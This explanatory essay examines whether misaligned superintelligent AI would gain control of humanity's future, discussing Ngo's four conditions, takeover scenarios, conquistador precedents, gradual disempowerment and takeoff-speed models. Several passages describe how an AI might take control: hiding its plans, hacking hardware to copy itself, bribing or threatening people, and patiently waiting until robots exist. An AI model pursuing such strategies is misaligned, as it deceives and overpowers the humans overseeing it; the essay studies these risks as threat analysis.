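# What would decide whether misaligned AGI gained control of humanity's future: speed, transparency, constrained deployment and coordination

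## The argument and its four conditions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across that range. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such systems would share human goals, and researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with those of its makers or of humanity. If a misaligned system is weak, its makers can switch it off. The serious worry is that a system too capable to be switched off might gain control of the future, meaning that it could settle humanity's long-run course and humans could no longer take that power back.

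Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, set out the case for this worry in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report of about 15,000 words that he posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. The existing arguments dissatisfied him. The early ones fitted modern machine learning badly, and the later ones were short and scattered. His own version starts from the observation that humans control the planet because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and build advanced technology. If AI systems become better than humans at those things and do not want to obey, humanity could end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In *AGI safety from first principles* he breaks this "second species" argument into four steps, and holds that without a concerted effort at prevention there is a significant chance of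 the following:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with humanity's.
4. The development of such systems would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The rest of this report assumes the first three steps of the argument and examines the fourth, that superintelligence with large-scale misaligned goals would take control. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo is most confident that people will build superintelligence, and next most confident in this fourth step. He has more doubt about whether the goals would be misaligned, and most about whether the systems would have large-scale goals at all. He ties only the fourth step to specific circumstances, which are the four conditions.

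Other writers still argue premise by premise but divide the argument differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises a version that Dung published in 2025. Its first premise is that people can build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, and its last is that misaligned AI would try to do so. In Dung's version, the capacity to take over belongs to the machine from the start, whereas for Ngo it also depends on the world around the machine.

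### Models, weights, agents and copies

Current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer) through a very long series of calculations. These calculations depend on numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The developer starts with arbitrary values and runs the network on huge quantities of text and tasks, while the algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. The trained model is, in practice, a file of weights and a fairly short program that runs it. The developer can look up any number in the file and still not know what goals, if any, the training has produced.

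An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, running in a loop. It takes an action, receives the result and selects the next one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this ability to act on other systems as the important difference from earlier generative AI. Ngo's argument needs agents that also pursue large goals over long periods without a person setting each task.

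A copy of a model is the same weights running on another computer. Training takes far more computing power than running does, so whoever has trained one AGI can run many copies of it. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 podcast interview, Ngo told Daniel Filan that copying probably makes little difference to alignment, because the copies will be as aligned or misaligned as the original. Copying does make a large difference to how AGI would spread. If a developer publishes the weights (an open-weight model), anyone can make copies and nobody can recall them.

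"AGI" is a loose term. Ngo described it to Filan as AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks because it has the same general intelligence, but admitted that nobody can yet say precisely what general intelligence is. In Ngo's *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a collection of colleagues' comments on a draft of the report, Ben Garfinkel disliked the phrase "human-level" because an AI's mix of skills may be nothing like a person's. AI systems could be superb at most things before they are passable at everything, in which case there may be no clear moment at which AGI arrives.

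In the same commentary, the philosopher Will MacAskill objected to calling AI misaligned with "our" goals. He said humanity has no common goals for an AI to conflict with, since most people mainly want to benefit themselves and those close to them. Ngo agreed that it is hard to say what alignment with humanity would be. He instead defined an AI as misaligned if it has goals that a vast majority of humans would not want fulfilled, a minimal definition that is enough for the argument.

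Misalignment is also different from making mistakes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates the difference with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An agent in a simple game was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept efficiently collecting keys it could not use. Its skill had carried over to the new situation, but it had learned the wrong goal.

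### Why the last step needs its own support

Superintelligent, misaligned agents would not automatically gain control. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo compared them to a modern human sent back to the stone age. Scientific knowledge makes people today far more capable than their ancestors, but Ngo very much doubted that one person with only that knowledge could take over the stone-age world. The traveller would be in one place, without infrastructure, and easy to kill.

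He weighs two general arguments against each other. The first is that intelligence brings power through new technology and large-scale coordination. Both helped humans dominate other species and drove later shifts of power such as the industrial revolution. On this view, the comparison that matters is between all the misaligned AGIs and all humans together with any aligned AGIs. If the misaligned AGIs are much better at inventing things and working together, they should accumulate more and more of the world's resources, unless people constrain them tightly or they fail to cooperate with each other.

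On the other hand, taking over the world is very hard, though several commentators on the draft disputed how hard. People in power who see their position eroding usually do something about it. People also reason much better about a concrete problem than about a distant one, and forecasts of large developments have a poor record. Solutions that nobody thought of in 2020 may therefore become obvious once everyone can see the danger.

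Ngo got past the stalemate over whether misaligned AGI would take control by asking what a takeover might look like and what would make it more or less likely.

### Two kinds of disaster

In the first kind, AI systems gain influence inside the existing economy and political order until humans cannot get it back. Ngo takes this mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano's story is roughly that training searches through a vast number of possible systems and keeps those that perform well. Some of the systems it finds may seek influence for its own sake, and these would perform well too, because good performance gets a system deployed. At first they make money for their owners and give sensible advice. People patch occasional failures, such as an automated company making off with the money. Meanwhile, companies, police forces and armies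 come to depend on automation. Eventually, Christiano writes, "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure", meaning many systems failing together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have no more reason to behave well. A war or a serious cyberattack might set off the collapse, or there might be no visible collapse, and military leaders might find one day that their orders have no effect.

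In this scenario, AIs gain power without any single one seizing the world. Ngo compares this to how large corporations already gain power even when most people disapprove of their goals, though he notes that corporations consist of humans, who pull them somewhat towards human values. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who describes an economy dominated by software copies of human minds but worries less about misalignment.

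Christiano's essay also describes a milder scenario, "going out with a whimper", in which AI optimises whatever society can measure, such as reported crimes or profits, and human intentions gradually stop influencing what happens. Ngo classes this as undesirable structural change, outside the takeover argument, and gives it little credence until someone has examined it more closely. The two scenarios are not sharply separate, since Christiano thinks the first could quickly turn into a takeover.

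The second kind of disaster is an older scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One AGI makes technological breakthroughs largely apart from the wider economy and uses them to seize control. The breakthroughs usually suggested are in nanotechnology, biotechnology and hacking, all at a superhuman level. Nobody can describe these scenarios in much detail because the technologies do not exist yet. Ngo still thinks it very likely that some future technology would give its sole owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others together. It is harder to say whether one AI could be the sole owner.

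Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's 2022 paper sketches two ways AI could gain control. In one, AI assistants take over more and more decisions until they effectively run large organisations. In the other, AGIs design new weapons and get access to the factories that can make them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control broadly enough to cover both, as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Expert opinion on how likely that is still varies greatly.

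### The four conditions

Ngo names four factors that affect whether humans could stay in control if they built AGI that was not fully aligned.

- **Speed of AI development** is how fast AI advances, and above all how long takeoff lasts, the period in which AI goes from about human level to superintelligence.
- **Transparency of AI systems** is how well people can understand and predict what a system is thinking and what it will do.
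- **Constrained deployment** is how tightly people limit where a system runs, what it can reach and which actions it can take.
- **Human political and economic coordination** is how well governments, companies and other developers can agree on precautions and keep to them when breaking ranks would pay.

Speed matters most for the breakthrough kind of disaster, a link Ngo makes himself. One AI can get a decisive lead only if it pulls ahead faster than its rivals, human and artificial, can catch up. Ngo does not match the other conditions to kinds of disaster, but the two stories suggest which kind each condition affects most.

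Constrained deployment matters most for a gradual takeover. The systems in Christiano's story hold power because people gave them jobs, so limiting those jobs directly limits their power. Against a single AI on the verge of a breakthrough, limits have to hold at fewer points, chiefly the developer's computers and their internet connection, but one failure could be enough for the AI to gain control. In Ngo's example, a misaligned superintelligence gets online and buys or hacks the hardware to run thousands of copies of itself.

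Coordination also matters more for the gradual kind. Christiano expects that a state that slowed down alone would quickly fall behind economically and militarily, so each state has a reason to keep automating even if all of them see the danger. In a sudden breakthrough, there might be no time to negotiate, and only agreements already in force would help.

Transparency seems to matter about equally in both scenarios. Influence-seeking systems succeed in Christiano's story because they look just like honest ones, and an AI planning a sudden seizure of power has to hide its plan until it can act. Anyone who could detect either system's intentions could shut it down before it took control.

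How much the two kinds of disaster differ also depends on the speed of takeoff. Christiano expected that a fast enough takeoff would make his scenario more like the older one, with the same basic problems arising inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

Ngo thought the realistic horizon for planning was the point at which AI systems become much better than humans at safety research, so he did not require the four conditions to hold forever. If those systems are aligned, and people use their research to build the next ones, the problem passes to researchers more capable than humans. Until that point, he advised coordinating to deploy transparent systems in constrained ways.

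### What the argument does and does not claim

MacAskill mainly worried that Ngo's draft focused on a fairly uncontroversial claim. This claim, Claim 1, is that if technology keeps progressing, history will at some point consist mainly of what AI systems do, and the result will probably not be what the reader wants. Claim 2 adds that the change will be fast and come within our lifetime, that people can affect it now with very long-lasting results, that it will end with one AI more powerful than all other agents combined, and that the right response is to give AI systems the same goals as their designers. MacAskill found each of these additions highly controversial, and thought they were what mattered to people deciding how much to prioritize AI safety.

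Ngo accepted that he was defending Claim 1, but denied that everyone already believes it. Some people do not think of AI systems as having goals separate from their users' goals. Some expect that giving AI the right goals will be easy, or that the outcome will differ from what we want only as our society differs from what our great-great-grandparents wanted. Others think humans will keep enough power that human choices will still mostly determine what happens, even if some AI systems have goals we dislike. This last group rejects the fourth step, and any argument with them has to be about the four conditions.

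Ngo deferred to other people's research on timing. He did not want the argument to depend on a very fast takeoff (less than a month). He thought a takeoff of under a decade was fairly plausible, and he did not expect his arguments to be very sensitive to whether it took closer to a month or a decade.

That seems odd from someone who puts speed first among his conditions. Part of the explanation is in the interview with Filan, where Ngo compares the speed of takeoff with how quickly institutions respond. The world took decades to start taking global warming seriously, and months or years to change its thinking about the coronavirus. By that standard ten years may be too short, and a month certainly is. In the report he also says that consensus would be much easier to build over decades than over weeks or months. So he seems to think that slowing takeoff from a month to a decade might change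 which kind of disaster threatens, but that takeoff would have to last much longer than a decade for humans to be reasonably safe.

MacAskill accepted the reply on Claim 1, then questioned how much early work on AI could change the outcome. If the transition is fast and ends in a single ruling AI, changing that AI's initial goals has enormous influence. If many generations of AI systems gradually come to make up most of the economy, he thought it much harder to change the outcome predictably by working on the early ones. A slow takeoff would then give people more time to react, but less assurance that their early fixes would last. One reader replied under the published commentary that slow transitions also offer chances to influence the outcome, when two ways of building AI are about equally useful in the short term but one is much safer.

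## What taking control would require

A misaligned AI could have a great deal of power without controlling the future. People who disagree about the fourth step of Ngo's argument often have different amounts of power in mind, so it helps to distinguish these amounts before asking how hard a takeover would be.

### Influence, advantage and control

Influence is the ability to change what happens. A decisive strategic advantage is far greater, because it is enough to overpower everyone else combined. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it depends on the situation, since a technology that could dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough to do so now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, so an actor that could wreck the world might still be unable to rule it. Control of the future also has to be irreversible.

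A large corporation has influence but usually not control. It can lobby ministers and move a town's jobs abroad, but it needs staff, customers and courts, and a government can break it up. Even the East India Company, which had its own army and ruled much of India, lost its territories to the British Crown in 1858.

A colonial power can have a decisive advantage over the people it rules and still eventually lose control. Spain dominated central Mexico from 1521 until Mexico became independent in 1821. But that rule lasted three centuries, and independence did not restore the societies that Spain had destroyed.

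An AI that ran most of an economy could gain irreversible control without ever having a decisive strategic advantage. It might have no weapons and no ability to win a war, and people might keep every legal right to switch it off. But if food distribution, payments and electricity all depended on it, and nobody remembered how to run them otherwise, switching it off could kill more people than any government would accept. We already depend on electricity in much the same way, but a misaligned AI would have its own goals and could use our dependence to pursue them.

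An actor can also have a decisive advantage and not use it. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It is doubtful that those few bombs gave it a decisive advantage over a country the size of the Soviet Union, but in any case the Americans did not try to conquer the world with them. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* uses this history to introduce Nick Bostrom's argument that many of the things that stop humans from exploiting a decisive advantage would not stop an AI. For example, people hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI with different goals might take the bet.

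In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separates the power to do things from power over other people. Only power over others necessarily comes at someone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and the power to do more, and so do the patients. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. That argument is about the power to do things, so it does not immediately follow that humans would lose any power.

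Bales then describes three ways humans might still lose out. AI systems could dominate people, controlling what they do without any legitimate claim to. They could incapacitate people, leaving them unable to feed themselves, form relationships and build good lives. Or they could disenfranchise humanity, which would lose its say in where civilisation goes. Ngo's fourth step is about disenfranchisement, which can happen without the other two. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of Earth's resources and live well while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Bales leaves open whether to call that disempowerment, partly because it is unclear how bad it would be.

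### The stone-age traveller and the conquistadors

Several commenters on Ngo's draft in 2020 thought his comparison with a modern human in the Stone Age made takeover look too hard.

Max Daniel, a researcher, doubted that the traveller would face organised resistance. People in the stone age lived in small, scattered groups, so no one could have raised an army. But the scattering would also hinder the traveller. There was no capital to capture or tax system to take over, and after winning the loyalty of one band, the traveller would have had to start again with the next.

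Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk, raised the issue of how fast an AI might think. The traveller thinks about as fast as the people he meets, but an AI might think much faster than its opponents. At a hundred times human speed, it would have more than three months of thinking time for each day of events. That would help enormously with negotiating, programming or planning a campaign, but less with anything that has to wait for a ship to arrive or an experiment to finish.

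The most detailed challenge to Ngo's intuition was Kokotajlo's (2020) *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a post for the research group AI Impacts about three occasions when a few Europeans gained power over far larger societies. The post responds to a simple model of conflict in which whoever wants to take over the world needs more power than everyone else combined.

After the Aztecs drove Hernán Cortés from their capital, Tenochtitlan, he sheltered in Tlaxcala, a city whose people were already considering rebelling against the Aztecs, and launched a general uprising. By Kokotajlo's account, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies for the final assault in May 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards were therefore between one in 80 and one in 200 of the attacking force. They still ended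 up in charge, because they later broke their treaties and subjugated their allies as well. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor and for a time ruled through the Incas' own institutions. A little earlier, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had taken key ports around the Indian Ocean, including Goa and Malacca, and so gained a hold over much of its trade.

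These cases do refute the simple model. Cortés never had more power than the rest of Mexico combined, but he used better weapons, experience of other conquests and skill at spotting local quarrels to take charge of a coalition that did most of the fighting.

Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and had not changed his overall opinion. But there is an obvious selection problem, because we remember Cortés for winning. In Pánfilo de Narváez's failed expedition, about 300 men landed in Florida in 1528 and four survived.

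The standard objection to using Cortés as a precedent is that disease helped him. Smallpox killed people on every side in Mexico, but it did the Aztecs terrible damage, including to their army's command, just when Cortés needed it, and he may not have won otherwise. Afonso had no such help in Asia, which suggests that disease does not fully explain European success. But Afonso took ports without conquering the empires behind them, so his case is also the weakest precedent for a takeover. An AI would not have the luck of a natural epidemic, although it might be able to create one.

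Cortés's reliance on local allies seems to me to carry over better to AGI. A commenter on *AGI safety from first principles* asked why anyone would expect a contest of "us" against the AIs. The commenter thought humans would very probably enlist AGIs in their conflicts with each other, and would remove constraints and hand over resources to avoid losing to a human rival they trusted even less. The Tlaxcalans allied with Cortés against the Aztecs for roughly that reason.

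The modern world also has plenty of power structures to capture, which makes it much more like the Inca empire than the stone age. A company, a ministry or a computer network will keep carrying out orders after the person giving them has changed. But Spain and Portugal could send the conquistadors more ships, while a misaligned AI's home base is a data centre that belongs to the people it would be trying to overpower.

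The discussion of Ngo's draft also included a proposal to measure how much cleverness helps in a struggle for power by counting how often a much abler player wins at Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players, each in charge of a European power, negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. Ngo did not trust the win rate as evidence. One problem is that every player starts with about a seventh of the armies on the board and wins by taking just over half of the supply centres. The stone-age traveller starts with no army, among people who have not agreed to play a game that ends when someone conquers the continent.

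### Power stations, factories and people

Unlike the traveller, who could eat what stone-age people ate, an AI needs chips that only a few factories can make and electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. If it killed or disabled those people, the grid might fail within days or weeks, and the AI's own data centres would lose power. On this view, the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy that the AI no longer needs humans, which takes time and is difficult to hide.

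Older takeover scenarios remove most of the AI's need for supply chains by giving it nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that could build almost anything from nearby materials. Sceptics reply that, even if such machines are possible, inventing them would probably take at least a year or so of real experiments. Game-playing AI improved very fast, but it could play millions of games at almost no cost and always knew who had won, whereas laboratory work is slow and failures use up materials.

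Even without nanotechnology, the AI might still manage with ordinary robots. In one thought experiment, every human dies at once, leaving a single AI with the abilities of a great scientist, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels from empty houses, and each new chip runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels last about 30 years and well-kept chips last for decades, so the AI has a long time to rebuild industry. It could also use simpler methods than ours. Chip factories now print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which requires some of the most complicated machines ever built. Electron beams can print fine patterns with much simpler machines. These are so slow that no company would fill whole warehouses with them, but an AI with no competitors might.

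Whether an AI could survive the failure of the power grid and recover depends largely on how much computing power it needs. The failure would be a setback for an AI that can run on one chip, but an AI that needs a large data centre would shut down, and two robots with a solar panel would be no use to it. Given how AI is currently built, the first dangerous systems are more likely to need a data centre, though computing requirements may well keep falling.

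An AI without its own robots could still act through people. It could earn or steal money to hire them, or it could bribe, trick or threaten them, and most would not need to know what they were working for. It could also wait and gather power slowly, as Joseph Stalin did when he spent years as General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party building up loyalists and breaking alliances one by one before he ruled by terror. Companies are already trying to automate factories and laboratories for their own reasons, so the AI could let them finish. Waiting would be risky, since people might discover its intentions or replace it with a newer model. I still think patience is the best answer to the supply-chain objection, which is strong against a sudden attack next month but much weaker against one that comes after humans have built the robots.

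An AI that depends on people also has a reason to trade with them. Bales points out that nations can often benefit from each other's labour more cheaply through trade than through war, and that an AI that used force would risk being shut down or facing an alliance of humans and other AI systems. An AI would gain from forcing people to work only while it was strong enough to overpower them but still needed their labour, and that period may be short or may never occur.

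Bales also argues, however, that an AI with unlimited ambitions might take the resources people live on even if it had no use for their labour and they posed no threat to it. And an AI that trades peacefully for years becomes richer and harder to do without. The difficulty of seizing power by force therefore makes a gradual disaster relatively more likely.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

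Ngo thought it very likely that people in power will act if they see their positions being eroded. This is surely right for a coup or a robot army, but less clear for a process in which every step looks profitable to the person who takes it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improved only step by step and no AI system ever tried to seize power. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems have never been able to function without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

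People influence the economy by earning wages and spending them on what they want, which leads companies to make those things. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the wages stop, and most people lose their spending power unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Young people will see less point in training for jobs that AI is about to take, which will make them even easier to replace. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which humans stay rich in absolute terms but most economic activity has nothing to do with them, and a worse one, in which AI systems outbid humans for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

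The argument about culture is less familiar. Some ideas spread even though they harm the people who hold them, but an ideology that ruined its followers has tended to disappear with them. This limit would no longer hold if AI systems could create, spread and consume culture among themselves. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

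States need citizens to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. The paper compares a future state that lives off the profits of AI with today's "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and can be less attentive to their people. Rulers also know that soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. An automated force would remove that check, and better surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

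Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct the others would move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies would also spend some of their growing profits on lobbying, and a country that held back alone would fall behind the others. People in power might understand all this and act on it, but handing more work to AI is usually what protects a manager from rival companies or a minister from rival states.

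The fullest criticism is in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes on the Alignment Forum. The critic accepts that most people could lose their power in this way but sees little reason why everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and a well-aligned AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from ever more copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Humans with money would still decide which culture sells. The critic also finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would all lose power against their will, since they are few enough to make a deal and would have truthful superintelligent advisers to warn them. The critic thinks scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI are about ten times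 less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from misalignment. The critic also suggests leaving much of the work until later, because people would have time to understand a slow problem and powerful AI to help with it.

I find the part about capital only half convincing. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost its position to entrepreneurs. Defenders of the argument reply that institutions, far more than individual people, build and use AI. Even if an AI faithfully did what a corporation or a ministry wanted, the institution might serve people much less well once it no longer needed them. But the objection about leaders is strong, because defenders still have to explain what would make the last few powerful people give up a position that they know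 they hold and want to keep.

The critic's attempt to repair the argument goes some way towards this. Suppose that about 20 AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. Using these systems brings an advantage, and people adopt beliefs that justify using them. They come to accept AI systems spending some resources on their own goals, and they prefer assistants that play down the long-run downsides. People who insist on truthful AI deploy less of it and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* treats this scenario as only possibly plausible.

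Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and that the humans in them look on passively. Real societies fight over technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries also differ too much for all of them to be likely to slide into disempowerment in the same way. The European Union is better placed to cushion job losses, and China's ruling party can control deployment more tightly.

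This is a fair criticism of how the scenarios are written, but the history supports Ngo's premise less than one might hope. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc defending it. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so if Kulveit and colleagues are right about the mechanism, resistance has its best chance while the economy still runs on human labour. The danger is also hardest to prove during that period.

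Most of this dispute is about what would happen if AI were well aligned. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* acknowledges that its reassurances are much weaker for the misaligned systems in Ngo's argument. A misaligned AI might not invest an owner's money honestly or give a president truthful warnings. People in power would still want to defend their positions, but they would depend for information on the same systems that threatened them.

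## Speed: when AI research would accelerate itself

People in power can defend their positions only if they have time to notice a threat and respond. *AGI safety from first principles* gives this as the main reason to care about the speed of AI development, because people will be less able to react if it is faster. How fast development might go depends largely on what happens once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which Ngo calls recursive improvement.

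### What people mean by speed

"Speed" can refer to when AGI arrives, how long AI then takes to become superintelligent, or whether progress is smooth or comes in a jump. Ngo's condition is mainly about the time from AGI to superintelligence, called the takeoff period. This is separate from the arrival date, since AGI could arrive in 2060 and become superintelligent within a week, or arrive in 2028 and take another thirty years.

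A takeoff can be fast without a sudden jump. Software that got 1% better every day would never jump, but after a year it would be about 38 times as good. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates the world economy takes more than twenty years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would include the fastest economic growth in history.

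If Ben Garfinkel's objection to the phrase "human-level" is right, takeoff has no clear starting point either. One reader of *AGI safety from first principles* asked why the takeoff period shouldn't start when AI is at 50% of human level. If AI is superhuman at programming years before it can manage a laboratory, it could speed up AI research long before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived. A takeoff measured from full AGI might then look very short only because most of the progress came earlier, and people would have had more warning than the length of that takeoff suggests.

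### Smooth progress or a jump

In the most extreme takeoff scenarios, AI capabilities jump before AI has changed much else in the world. Ngo gives three arguments against such a jump. Many competing researchers are trying to build general abilities into AI and gradually getting better at it, so they are unlikely to overlook an easy discovery that would produce a huge gain. Computing power, which some people think is the main driver of AI progress, grows fairly smoothly. And historically, technological progress has been continuous much more often than it has come in jumps. Chess programs, for example, improved steadily and predictably over decades.

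Human evolution is the usual counterexample. Natural selection is competitive too, and brains grew gradually, yet within a few million years one line of apes became vastly more powerful than all the others. Ngo suggests this happened because cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on what the last one learned, was an easy gain that no earlier species had made. Natural selection has no foresight, but AI developers deliberately look for gains of that kind. This makes a jump less likely but doesn't rule one out, since researchers can only look where they think there is something to find.

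Evidence from game-playing AI doesn't fully support either side. AlphaGo (which played Go), AlphaStar and OpenAI Five (which played video games) each took a long time to reach the level of a top amateur and then quickly became superhuman. The range between a good human and the best human may therefore be so narrow that AI could cross it quickly without any sudden jump in ability. But games are much easier to practise than most work, so progress in other areas may not follow the same pattern.

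Ngo points out that all three of his arguments are compatible with continuous progress that keeps getting faster as AI contributes more to AI research. Even if all three are right, they don't show that takeoff will be slow.

### Ngo's test, and why it needs a scale

Ngo proposes a test for whether recursive improvement would speed up progress. If an AGI becomes more intelligent by some amount δ, does the intelligence of the best successor it can build increase by more than δ or by less?

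Say the first AGI builds a successor that is 10 points more intelligent than itself. If each extra point in the builder adds 1.2 points to what it can build, the next gains are 12 points and then 14.4, and they keep growing. If each point adds only 0.8, the next gains are 8 and then 6.4, and intelligence levels off 50 points above the first AGI.

Whether the programs pass this test depends on how intelligence is measured. Toby Ord (2026) illustrates this with chess ratings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The standard Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning, and 400 extra points multiply those odds by ten. Suppose each chess program designs a successor rated 400 points higher. Measured in Elo, a builder that is 400 points better produces a successor that is also 400 points better, so the two gains are equal. Measured by strength,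 the same programs score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Raising the builder from 1 to 10, a gain of 9, raises its successor from 10 to 100, a gain of 90, so the programs pass the test.

There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so the test has no definite answer as it stands. Some questions have the same answer on many scales. For example, Ord shows that if a capability would grow without limit by some finite date, so would its logarithm. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the scale.

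Some scales can also mislead by going to infinity. One is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if a model has a 50% chance of completing it. A model that never failed at the kinds of task tested would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be bad at learning from a few examples or at anything else the test left out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that AI would pass some version of the test. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements to the brain evidently did not become drastically harder to find. Humans then gained enormously from farming, science and computers, but could not use those gains to make their brains bigger or faster. An AI could use its gains to improve its own mind, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than ours.

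Ngo thinks this is a strong argument that progress will eventually become much faster, but he is much less sure when that will happen. The loop might make little difference until AI is already superintelligent, in which case takeoff, as he defines it, would still be slow.

Some evidence also points against such an acceleration. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. The easy discoveries were made first, and AI researchers would have to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the rest.

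### The economists' version

To compare the two effects, economists use a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. It avoids measuring intelligence directly. Let S be the quality of AI software, for instance how efficiently it turns computing power into results, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then:

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress, and less than 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new improvements become as the software gets better.

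While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where the returns parameter r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

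If λ is 1, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a year:

| r | Length of successive doublings, in months | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | accelerates |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | continues at the same exponential rate |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | slows down |

At r = 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. That can't happen, so some limit must slow the doublings before then.

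Ord thinks the most likely limit is the generation time, his term for how long it takes to go once around the loop. An AI has to design and train a successor before the successor can do any research, and large training runs can now take three months or more. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, so finite gains per generation can't add up to infinite progress. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while AI cuts the generation time from human to machine speed, then continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

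Progress could go a long way before levelling off. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. So a period of accelerating progress, with r above 1, might bring a very large increase in capability even if it were short.

Acceleration would also make a lead more valuable. If software quality doubles every year, a developer six months ahead of its nearest rival has software about 1.4 times as good. If quality doubles every two months, the same lead makes its software eight times as good. A small lead could therefore become the decisive advantage described in older takeover scenarios.

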